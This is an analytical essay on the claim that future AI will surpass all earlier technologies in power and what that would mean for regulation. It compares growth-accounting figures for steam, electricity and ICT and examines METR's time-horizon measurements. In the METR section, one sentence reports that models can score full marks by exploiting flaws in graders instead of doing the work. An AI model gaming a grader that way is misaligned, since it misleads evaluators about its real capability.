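# The claim that future AI will be more powerful than any earlier technology, and what it implies for regulation

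## The claim and the argument built on it

Several AI companies and many researchers argue that future artificial intelligence (AI) should be regulated in a special way because they expect it to be more powerful than any earlier technology. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, stated this view briefly in *Governance of superintelligence*, a post published in May 2023. They wrote that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would have "power beyond any technology yet created".

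That sentence comes near the end of the post, in a passage about what regulators should leave alone. The post first makes three proposals. The leading developers should coordinate, either in a joint project set up by major governments or through an agreement that caps how fast AI capability may grow each year. An international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (which inspects nuclear sites), should oversee every project above some threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect and audit systems, check them against safety standards and restrict their deployment. Finally, researchers have to work out how to make a superintelligence safe, which the three authors called an open question.

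Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects could develop models without licences or audits. To OpenAI, the risks of the systems of 2023 seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies. The claim about power is the reason both for putting AI above the threshold under an inspectorate and for exempting the rest, since OpenAI thought regulators would lose focus on the systems above the threshold if they applied similar standards to much weaker technology.

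The exempt class covered the products OpenAI was then selling, so some suspicion of the division is reasonable. But people with less to gain have drawn the same line. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) was written by 25 researchers, most of them at universities. They wanted to protect small and predictable models from undue bureaucracy and to direct the closest scrutiny at the few most powerful systems. OpenAI has also kept the line while asking for more regulation above it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety rules that would bind a handful of well-resourced laboratories and exempt start-ups and small developers.

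### How developers build and measure AI models

The AI models at issue are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers or more. To train a language model, developers feed it enormous quantities of text and have it predict what comes next. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the errors. Developers don't program the resulting abilities by hand, and often discover them only by testing, sometimes after release. In post-training, they refine the model for particular kinds of work, for instance by rewarding good answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, found that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from letting a model use more computing power while answering.

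Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*, a post on the legal blog Inside Privacy. A laptop performing a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to do that many. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, which makes it a convenient measure for regulators, but it doesn't account for capabilities a model gains after training.

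Capability means what a system can do on the tasks people give it. Researchers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models. Results can be uneven across tasks. At the start of 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, leading systems reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad but still had trouble counting objects in a picture.

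A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a frontier model from 2023 is ordinary in 2026. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but most people who use the term mean AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than that. A technology's power is how much it, or the people using it, can change the world. Power differs from capability because a system can score very well on tests and change little.

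### Two readings of the claim

Alan Turing made an early version of the claim in 1951, when he said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far outdoes any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the process is now usually called recursive self-improvement. He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Good thought human survival depended on building the machine early, and he did not conclude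 that governments should restrain the work.

Good made two claims. The first was that if someone builds an ultraintelligent machine, an intelligence explosion will follow. The second, in a passage that Vinge (1993) quotes in *Technological Singularity*, was that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, and the first claim remains untested because nobody has built one since.

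OpenAI's sentence about power allows the same two readings. On the conditional reading, superintelligence would be extraordinarily powerful if anyone built it, which is close to true by definition. The 2023 post introduces superintelligence as AI dramatically more capable than AGI. The philosopher David Chalmers sets a higher bar in *The Singularity* (2010), requiring a system at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. If such a system existed, it would be odd to deny that it could do a great deal. But these definitions are about intelligence, so they don't by themselves establish the claim about power. Chalmers moves from one to the other quickly, remarking that systems whose outputs seem superintelligent would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

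Read as a forecast, the claim is that such systems will arrive soon, and the 2023 post gives little support for this. It called it "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations, which means only that nobody can rule it out. The post attached no probability and gave no data. The system it described also falls some way short of superintelligence. Very large corporations are powerful, but many already exist, and societies have more or less found ways to govern them. To conclude that AI will be more powerful than any earlier technology, one has to add something, such as a great many copies of the system or a further round of improvement. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors add both. They point out that AI systems can run in millions of copies and that progress in AI already helps to produce more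 progress, and they see no fundamental reason for it to stop at the human level.

OpenAI's later forecasts are firmer. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), the company was "pretty confident" that in 2028 or later it would have systems that could make significant discoveries, and it expected AI to manage tasks that take a person days or weeks "soon". Ten months later Lehane reported that AI agents could already do some research tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. In June 2026 Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected AI to be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028 alongside human researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. This goal was more cautious than the fully autonomous researcher the company had announced the previous autumn. Forecasts like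 these can turn out wrong by a known date, which makes them easier to test than the earlier "conceivable", but none of them is a forecast of superintelligence itself.

The difference between the readings matters for regulation, as Chalmers's version of the argument illustrates. He held that there will be human-level AI "before long", AI beyond any human soon after, and superintelligence soon after that, unless something like a disaster or a deliberate decision to prevent it gets in the way. He stipulated that "before long" means within centuries. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, although he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat more than half. The conclusion is philosophically interesting on any of these timetables, but a legislature could accept every step, assume a timetable of centuries, and sensibly do nothing this decade. Rules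 made now would impose burdens now, and later legislators would know far more about the machines.

How urgent regulation is depends on how soon the systems will arrive compared with the lead time of regulation, which is the time between a decision to regulate and the rules taking effect. Suppose the lead time is five years. If superintelligence is forty years off, a government loses little by waiting for better evidence, but if it is four years off, a government that starts today is already late. The conditional reading contains no dates, so it can't be used to tell these cases apart.

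The forecast does not have to be confident, since a moderate chance of early arrival might be reason enough to prepare. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors propose rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches set capability milestones and relax if progress slows, so that people who disagree about dates could still agree on a law. This is probably the best way to act on the conditional reading alone, but it still partly depends on the forecast. Somebody has to set up and pay for an institution that can tell when AI has reached a milestone, and the case for doing that in 2026 rather than 2050 depends on a belief about timing.

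### The argument in five premises

With the forecast written in, the argument from power to regulation has five premises:

1. AI capability has grown fast and steadily.
2. The growth will continue for some years.
3. Capability at that level becomes power in the world.
4. That power would exceed any earlier technology's.
5. Power of that size, arriving at that speed, calls for rules made in advance.

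Past growth matters here mainly as evidence about future growth, and that inference is open to doubt. The *International AI Safety Report* treats three paths to 2030 as plausible: progress slows or levels off because data or energy runs short, continues at its recent pace, or accelerates sharply because AI speeds up AI research. Much of the practical disagreement is about which path to plan for. Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for binding rules in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he assumes that the trend needs to hold for only another year or two.

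The step from capability to power is easy to miss because "powerful" covers both in ordinary speech. OpenAI has described a case where greater capability did not bring greater power, at least for a while. For decades, people treated the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, as a great milestone. After computers passed the popular version, the company observed in 2025 that the result was some great new products but not much change in the world. Those who regard AI as a "normal technology" expect this pattern to continue, with society adapting as it did to the printing press and the internet. OpenAI would reply that the test was a poor guide to what later systems can do, and that most people use only a fraction of what current systems can do.

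Most regulation of AI can be justified without claiming that AI will be more powerful than any earlier technology. Governments certify aircraft and license medicines without first requiring proof that either is the most powerful technology ever made. Someone who rejects the claim can therefore still favour strict rules for AI. The claim is needed to justify measures that go beyond the treatment of other dangerous technologies, such as a cap on how fast the whole field may advance. In 2023 OpenAI cited nuclear energy and synthetic biology as precedents for acting before harm occurs, which leaves open whether AI would be more powerful than either. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors argue that AI differs from other technologies in its potential to act and develop ideas on its own, progress explosively, behave adversarially and cause irreversible damage. However, a technology could have all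 four properties without being the most powerful in history.

The call for rules in advance is a policy judgement that no measurement of AI could establish. Good believed in the machine's power and drew nearly the opposite conclusion, advising that it be built early. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors think the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of preparing too soon. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also led, is more guarded. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. OpenAI said in 2025 that typical regulation may not achieve much if superintelligence comes in a way that society cannot adapt to by normal means. If AI is that powerful, rules would be more necessary but also harder to make effective.

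An objection to one premise doesn't refute the others. If AI capability stopped growing next year, the systems already in use would remain, and so would any case for regulating them. If capability kept growing but took decades to change the economy, governments could write rules gradually and correct them as they learned. And if AI became only as powerful as nuclear technology, few people would think this defeated the case for regulation.

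### Degrees of regulation

"Regulation" covers measures of very different weight, and an argument strong enough for one may be far too weak for another. From lightest to heaviest, the main options are:

- Existing law only. Courts and agencies apply general law on fraud, privacy, negligence and product safety to AI, and legislators add nothing specific to it.
- Transparency duties. Developers must publish how they manage risks and what their tests found, and must report serious incidents. They may still release whatever they choose.
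- Mandatory testing with power to block release. A public agency, or a private body that the government has authorised, tests each frontier model, and the government can stop or reverse the release of a model that poses unacceptable risks.
- Limits on development. A government, or an agreement among developers, restricts the making of the systems, for example through a cap on training compute or on yearly growth in capability. Such a limit can take effect before a dangerous model exists.
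- A ban. The law forbids anyone to build AI above a certain level, either permanently or until some condition holds.

OpenAI's 2023 post combined several of these. OpenAI wanted testing and perhaps limits on development for superintelligence, but thought society's likely approaches were enough for the AI of the time. It argued against trying to stop superintelligence altogether, because the benefits were too large. The cost of building it was also falling every year and the number of developers was growing, so OpenAI thought prevention would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might not work. OpenAI returned to limits in November 2026, when Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

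## What makes one technology more powerful than another

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, once called AI "more profound than fire or electricity". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, quote the remark and ask what it could mean. If power is how much a technology, or the people using it, can change the world, one still has to decide which changes count. At least six measures are possible, and they put technologies in different orders:

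- Destructive capacity: the most death and damage that an attack or accident involving the technology could cause.
- Contribution to economic output: how much more people produce because of it.
- Breadth of use: how many industries and parts of life it reaches.
- Ability to produce other technologies: how much it speeds up further invention.
- Individual reach: the most harm or benefit that one person with ordinary money and training can cause with it.
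- Autonomy: how much it can do without a person directing it.

Political scientists often define power differently. In *The Machinery of Power*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2021) define it as one actor's influence over another's behaviour, and call AI a "general-purpose power technology" because it can do many of the information-processing tasks that people use to exert this influence. Power in this sense is partly relative, so a technology could change who rules a country without enabling humanity to do anything new.

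### Contribution to economic output

Economic historians have put numbers on economic output going back to the eighteenth century. They estimate a technology's contribution with growth accounting, which splits the growth of labour productivity (output per worker or per hour of work) into two parts. Workers may produce more because they have more equipment, which economists call capital deepening. The rest is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), meaning extra output from the same labour and capital. As a formula:

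growth of Y/L = α × growth of K/L + growth of A

Here Y is output, L is labour, K is capital, A is TFP, and α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Using that share as the weight assumes that markets pay capital roughly what it adds to production. Suppose α is a third, equipment per hour of work grows by 3% a year, and output per hour grows by 2%. Equipment then accounts for one percentage point of the growth and TFP for the other. Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate it as the growth that equipment doesn't account for. That remainder includes better management, economies of scale and mistakes in the data as well as better technology.

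To isolate one technology's contribution to growth, economists do the same calculation for its equipment alone, then add the productivity gains in supplying that equipment. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts did this for Britain. Between 1870 and 1910, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, and income from steam engines was about 2.2% of national income. Multiplying the two gives 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. Over the same period, the annual cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices. With 9.7 million horsepower in use by 1910, the saving was about £38 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over the forty years, that adds another 0.05 points a year. Steam engines in factories and mines therefore contributed about 0.14 points a year, and railways another 0.07.

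*Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021) gives later estimates for steam, electricity, and information and communications technology (ICT). Its figure for steam after 1870 is somewhat higher than Crafts's 2003 estimate.

| Technology and country | Period | Contribution to labour-productivity growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1830 | 0.01 |
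| | 1830–1870 | 0.30 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1919 | 0.10 |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.14, or 0.37 with spillovers |
| | 1929–1941 | 0.20 |
| ICT, United States | 1974–1995 | 0.77 |
| | 1995–2004 | 1.50 |
| | 2004–2012 | 0.64 |

Spillovers are gains to a technology's users. For example, once each machine in a factory had its own electric motor, owners no longer had to arrange the factory around a central engine and could put up lighter, single-storey buildings.

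On these figures ICT comes first by a wide margin. Compounded, they imply that ICT raised American labour productivity by roughly 40% in 38 years, while steam raised Britain's by a little under 30% in 150. Steam barely raised productivity during the classic decades of the Industrial Revolution. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but in 1830 steam still supplied no more of Britain's power than water did. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, cites an estimate that without Watt's engine British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower. Steam's largest effect came about 80 years after Watt's patent, whereas electricity's came about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts thought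 that computers were raising productivity quickly by historical standards, and that the puzzle was why economists had expected more.

The ranking is less certain than such precise figures make it look. In 2001 Crafts put electricity's contribution in the 1920s at 0.98 percentage points a year, which would place it ahead of ICT's contribution before 1995. The 2021 figure is 0.37. Most of the difference comes from the allowance for spillovers, which economists have no agreed way of measuring. American statisticians also adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, and nobody has made the same adjustment for steam engines. Crafts estimated that this overstates ICT's relative contribution by a little under 0.2 points a year, which is too little to put steam ahead of ICT but enough to matter in a comparison with electricity.

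How much a technology raises productivity also depends on the country using it. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compares electric power in the factories of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and finds that productivity gains varied widely between economies, with no general boost. Part of electricity's apparent power may therefore have come from particular countries' ability to use it.

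Growth accounting also does not show how much poorer people would have been without a technology, since they might have built more of its substitutes, such as canals and water wheels. A technology can change daily life more than it changes measured output. Economists still disagree about how ICT compares with electricity. Robert Gordon has argued that ICT is less important than electricity, while Jovanovic and Rousseau conclude that the two eras were similar.

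### General-purpose and transformative technologies

Economists call steam, electricity and computers general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the standard account in 1995, with three criteria: the technology spreads to most sectors, it keeps improving and so becomes cheaper to use, and it makes it easier to invent new products and processes. These criteria indicate little about the size of a technology's effect, so steam qualified even though it added very little to growth for decades.

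Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted a scale that could also take in nuclear weapons, which changed the world without spreading through the economy. They begin with practically irreversible change, which a motivated group could not undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. They then ask how broad the change is and how extreme, and arrive at three levels:

- Narrowly transformative technology irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
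- Transformative technology changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did.
- Radically transformative technology is also extreme enough to shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as happened in the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

The examples at the top of this scale are whole periods of history. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no consensus that any single technology has caused change of that size on its own, although the domestication of plants and steam power may have triggered it. If they are right, AI would have to surpass something like electricity to be the most powerful technology so far, and an AI that had as much effect as the entire Industrial Revolution would easily do so.

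However, they point out that AI is arguably a method that yields a cluster of technologies, such as language processing, computer vision and robotics. Crediting AI with everything in the cluster favors AI in a comparison unless we credit other technologies in the same way. If we credit electricity with everything that runs on it, its total impact includes that of ICT and will include that of AI.

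### Bombs, farms and pathogens

The hydrogen bomb is the most destructive technology, but it ranks near the bottom on almost every other measure of power. The first full-scale test, in 1952, released about 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Such weapons have permanently altered relations between great powers, but they have few other uses, and in an account of economic growth they would appear mainly as a cost. They also give ordinary individuals no power. A president with launch authority can do enormous harm within hours, but only because thousands of people have built and maintained the arsenal.

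Electricity is powerful because societies depend on it, though it is far less destructive than the bomb and took decades to spread. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that trying to eliminate it now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, because health care and international trade rely on it. This dependence grew gradually, without anyone deciding that it should.

Farming changed human life more deeply than electricity did, but it took thousands of years. Suppose, for illustration, that it multiplied the world's output by a hundred over 10,000 years. Output would have grown by less than 0.05% a year, about a seventh of what steam contributed at its peak. Annual growth favours technologies that spread fast, so it would rank them differently from total growth, which favours old ones. Writing is even harder to score because it produced little directly, yet law, accounting and science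 all depend on it. If we credit inventions with everything later built on them, the oldest will always rank highest and the comparison becomes pointless. A more useful measure is how much faster people invent things once they have the technology.

Engineered pathogens score close to zero for economic output and breadth, but they are frightening because a small group might be able to make one. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen writes that many people consider this the most imminent risk, and notes that researchers once accidentally made mousepox far more lethal. A pathogen is also, in a sense, more autonomous than a bomb, because it spreads without anyone directing it. It may evolve, but it can't choose a target or plan a way around a quarantine.

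More broadly, Nielsen fears "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that a few people with typical education and resources could use to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but Nielsen expects scientists will eventually find one if research continues under existing institutions.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed a related idea, the vulnerable world hypothesis, in a 2019 paper. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are technologies that greatly increase human welfare, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis, as quoted in *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*, is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, global governance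 is weak, people have very varied motives, and states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting illegally. *Civilizational vulnerabilities* explains that states cannot reliably prevent even acts that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* gives the minimum for devastation as the death of 15% of the world's population or a loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade.

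Bostrom uses a thought experiment about "easy nukes" to separate how destructive a weapon is from how easily an individual can obtain it. If physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials, each bomb would have been no more destructive than a real one, but civilisation would probably not have lasted long. In reality, only a few states have the bomb because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to obtain. Bostrom also considers dangers that do not depend on lone individuals, such as weapons that give an advantage to whoever strikes first.

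One weakness of the urn metaphor is that it can make a black ball look inevitable, even though people have some choice about which technologies they develop and in what order. Nielsen observes that whether a recipe is ruinous also depends partly on existing defences, so a pathogen that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is immune. Like the conditional reading of OpenAI's claim, the hypothesis contains no dates.

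### The case for putting AI first

The main argument for ranking advanced AI above all these technologies is that it could invent others. People used intelligence to invent the plough, the generator and the bomb. A more intelligent machine could invent whatever people can and more, so its power would include that of everything it might invent. Good's argument about the ultraintelligent machine rests on the same idea.

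AI also has advantages over human inventors. Training a physicist takes more than twenty years, whereas a company can copy a finished model as soon as it has the chips to run it. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, expects that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people and form groups larger and more effective than any human ones. A system running at a hundred times human speed would do a year of human thinking in less than four days.

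Some economists make a more modest version of the argument. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the first Industrial Revolution mattered less for its short-run effect on productivity than for the "invention of a new method of invention", which raised the long-run rate of technological progress. AI could have a similar effect if it makes research more productive. *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on productivity, distribution and growth* (2024), an OECD paper, describes AI's capacity for autonomy and self-improvement as unique.

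Autonomy seems to be new, at least if it means choosing one's own steps towards a goal. Earlier machines outdid people at particular jobs, but people still decided which jobs to do. Aguirre treats autonomy, generality (the range of tasks a system can handle) and intelligence as separate properties, and argues that people are so effective because they have all three.

The weak point is the premise that intelligence made every other technology. People have had much the same brains for about 100,000 years, and for most of that time they lived as hunter-gatherers. The large changes since then came from the tools and knowledge that each generation inherited, and from institutions that let strangers cooperate. Watt was clever, but engineers needed most of another century to improve on the original engine. They had to design better boilers, and they did not properly understand why high pressure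 saved coal until physicists had worked out the theory of heat. By the early twentieth century, the best engines used about a sixth of the coal that Watt's needed for the same power. Crafts and Woltjer also stress social capability, the economists' term for the skills, business organisation and institutions that a country needs to absorb new technology.

Nielsen discusses a similar objection, that science depends on many facts somebody has to observe, sometimes over long periods, so "an army of super-Einsteins" might help surprisingly little. Physical work also limits how much of the economy AI can take over. Kishtainy (2025) notes in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that to take over completely, AI would have to learn to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe crying toddlers.

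These objections show that power does not follow automatically from intelligence, but they apply less to AI than to a solitary genius. A language model learns from a large part of what people have written, so it starts with much of their accumulated knowledge, and copies of it can divide up work. It does not start with laboratories, factories, legal rights or people's trust. It would have to build these or obtain them from people, and much of the disagreement is about how long that would take. Nielsen expects that superintelligence would remove many of the present bottlenecks in science and then run into new ones. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, finds that past general-purpose technologies transformed societies very gradually, but thinks that if AI replaced human labour in most domains, the closest parallels would be the Neolithic Revolution, when people took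 up farming, and the Industrial Revolution.

The argument therefore gives a fairly good reason to think that advanced AI could rank first for autonomy and for the ability to produce other technologies. It gives only an indirect reason to rank AI first for destructive capacity, because a system would have to invent or gain control of something at least as dangerous as a nuclear arsenal. To rank first for annual economic contribution, AI would have to add more than the 1.5 points a year that ICT added around the turn of the century.

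### Which measures matter for regulation

A legislature doesn't need to settle the overall ranking, because different measures of power matter for different laws. Safety rules depend mainly on destructive capacity and autonomy. Where the worst accident is limited, regulators can let people use a technology and learn from what goes wrong, as they have with cars. They can't do that if a single failure might kill millions. Autonomy affects who can prevent the harm. If a machine does only what its user directs, the law can license users and punish misuse, but if it acts by itself, the developer has to do more to prevent harm before release.

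Aguirre's proposals follow this logic. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, meaning they would be liable for harm even if they had not been negligent. More limited and controllable systems would get lighter treatment. Nielsen thinks that the amount of power a system confers matters more than whether it has an operator. An obedient superintelligence could do terrible damage for Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that sought weapons to kill nearly everyone. Nielsen is right about the size of the harm, but the two dangers need different remedies. Governments can restrict such a group's access to a dangerous tool, but restricting access does not stop a system that acts against the wishes of everyone, including its developer. A narrow and obedient program that designed pathogens might also escape Aguirre's strictest rules, so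 regulators also need to consider how much harm a system would let one person do.

Economic output matters more for tax and labour policy. If a technology raises output by replacing workers, income may move from wages to profits, and governments that rely on taxing wages will have to adjust. Growth accounts alone don't show how workers will fare. Kishtainy describes how British output per worker rose in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution while real wages stagnated, and power looms later reduced hand-loom weavers to bare survival. Crafts was less gloomy in the 2021 paper on AI, and did not consider the period a template for a general-purpose technology seriously harming living standards. Even so, according to the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, the research supports policies that lower the costs of adjustment and help workers into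 new jobs.

The more fields a technology is used in, the more existing agencies have to deal with it, from medical regulators to financial ones. Its ability to produce other technologies affects how quickly those agencies' rules go out of date.

OpenAI's 2023 statement about AI's power does not specify a measure, but the company's proposal for an international inspectorate makes sense only under some measures of power. An AI that added 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth would match ICT's peak contribution, and no government thought the computer boom of the late 1990s required international inspectors. A model that could guide one untrained person through making a pandemic virus would need strict controls even if it added nothing to economic output.

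## How fast AI capability is growing

The argument from power to regulation starts with the premise that AI capability has grown fast and steadily. Because future systems can't be tested yet, the evidence has to come from comparing current models with those of earlier years. Ordinary benchmark scores are poor evidence of steady, fast growth. A score can't rise above 100%, so a benchmark that separates the best models one year may not separate them the next. It is also impossible to tell from the scores alone whether going from 40% to 50% was a larger step than going from 80% to 90%. Two groups try to avoid these problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, and the research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into a single scale.

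### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete at a stated success rate, where length means the time a skilled person would need. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures this time by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to complete each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

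METR then gives the same tasks to a model, along with software that lets it use tools. The model gets six independent attempts at each task, and a program scores them. Staff review suspicious runs, because a model can get full marks by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

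P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here P is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half.

Suppose h is 16 hours and b is 0.6. Each doubling of a task's length then cuts the odds of success by about 45%. At the 80% horizon, P is 0.8 and the odds of success are four to one, so b(log₂ h − log₂ t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 halvings below 16 hours, or about 3.2 hours. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of roughly five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

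A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended, as some readers assume from the name. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. At a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success still varies from task to task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

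### The doubling time

METR's first paper on the measure, in March 2025, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, revised the estimates using 228 tasks instead of 170. The new set includes 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. The doubling times for the 50% horizon on the two sets are as follows.

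| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The two sets agree exactly for the whole period partly because METR reused its earlier estimates for the oldest models instead of retesting them. In both sets, the doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later. This could mean that progress sped up around 2024, but estimates for shorter periods are less certain because they are based on fewer models.

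The estimated growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, though the models were largely the same. The trend became steeper because METR's estimates for two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for the 2025 model GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR considers the new set of tasks an improvement overall but thinks it probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty.

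On the revised tasks, the 50% horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The second figure is much less certain, with a confidence interval from under three hours to about twelve. The estimate for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about twelve hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the twelve-hour estimate literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The intervals widen because METR estimates the horizon from where a model starts to fail, and the best models failed very few of the tasks. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

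In its February progress report, METR (2026) acknowledged that it needed much longer tasks. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, METR posted a notice that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave an update with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This doubling time, about 110 days, means tenfold growth in a year. It is about half the figure in the first paper, but it lies between the January estimates for models since 2023 and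 since 2024, so it isn't evidence of a further acceleration during 2026. Some press accounts, such as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), confusingly give the original chart a doubling time of four months.

### Errors in the human times

All these figures depend on how long people take to complete the tasks, and METR's method treats those times as exactly known. In November 2026, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results without that assumption in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

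The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves because some errors in the human times cancel out. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor too, and the ratio between this year's horizon and last year's doesn't change. Errors that grow with the length of the task don't cancel. If METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, for example, long tasks would look shorter than they are for an average expert, and METR would have underestimated the growth. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

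Uncertain task lengths can also exaggerate the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. If METR underestimates how long some hard tasks take, a model seems to fail at easy tasks, and the curve looks flatter than it should. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though it could not rule out no change. In the worked example, the correction would lower the 50% horizon from 16 hours to about 11 and raise the 80% horizon from 3.2 hours to about 3.9, so the 50% horizon would be about three times the 80% horizon instead of five.

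A logistic curve may be the wrong shape for some models. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an estimated 50% horizon of 59 minutes, succeeded at almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It failed every task lasting two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. This is a fair criticism of that model's horizon, but it would affect the trend only if the fit were consistently wrong in one direction for older models but not newer ones, or the reverse.

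### The Epoch Capabilities Index

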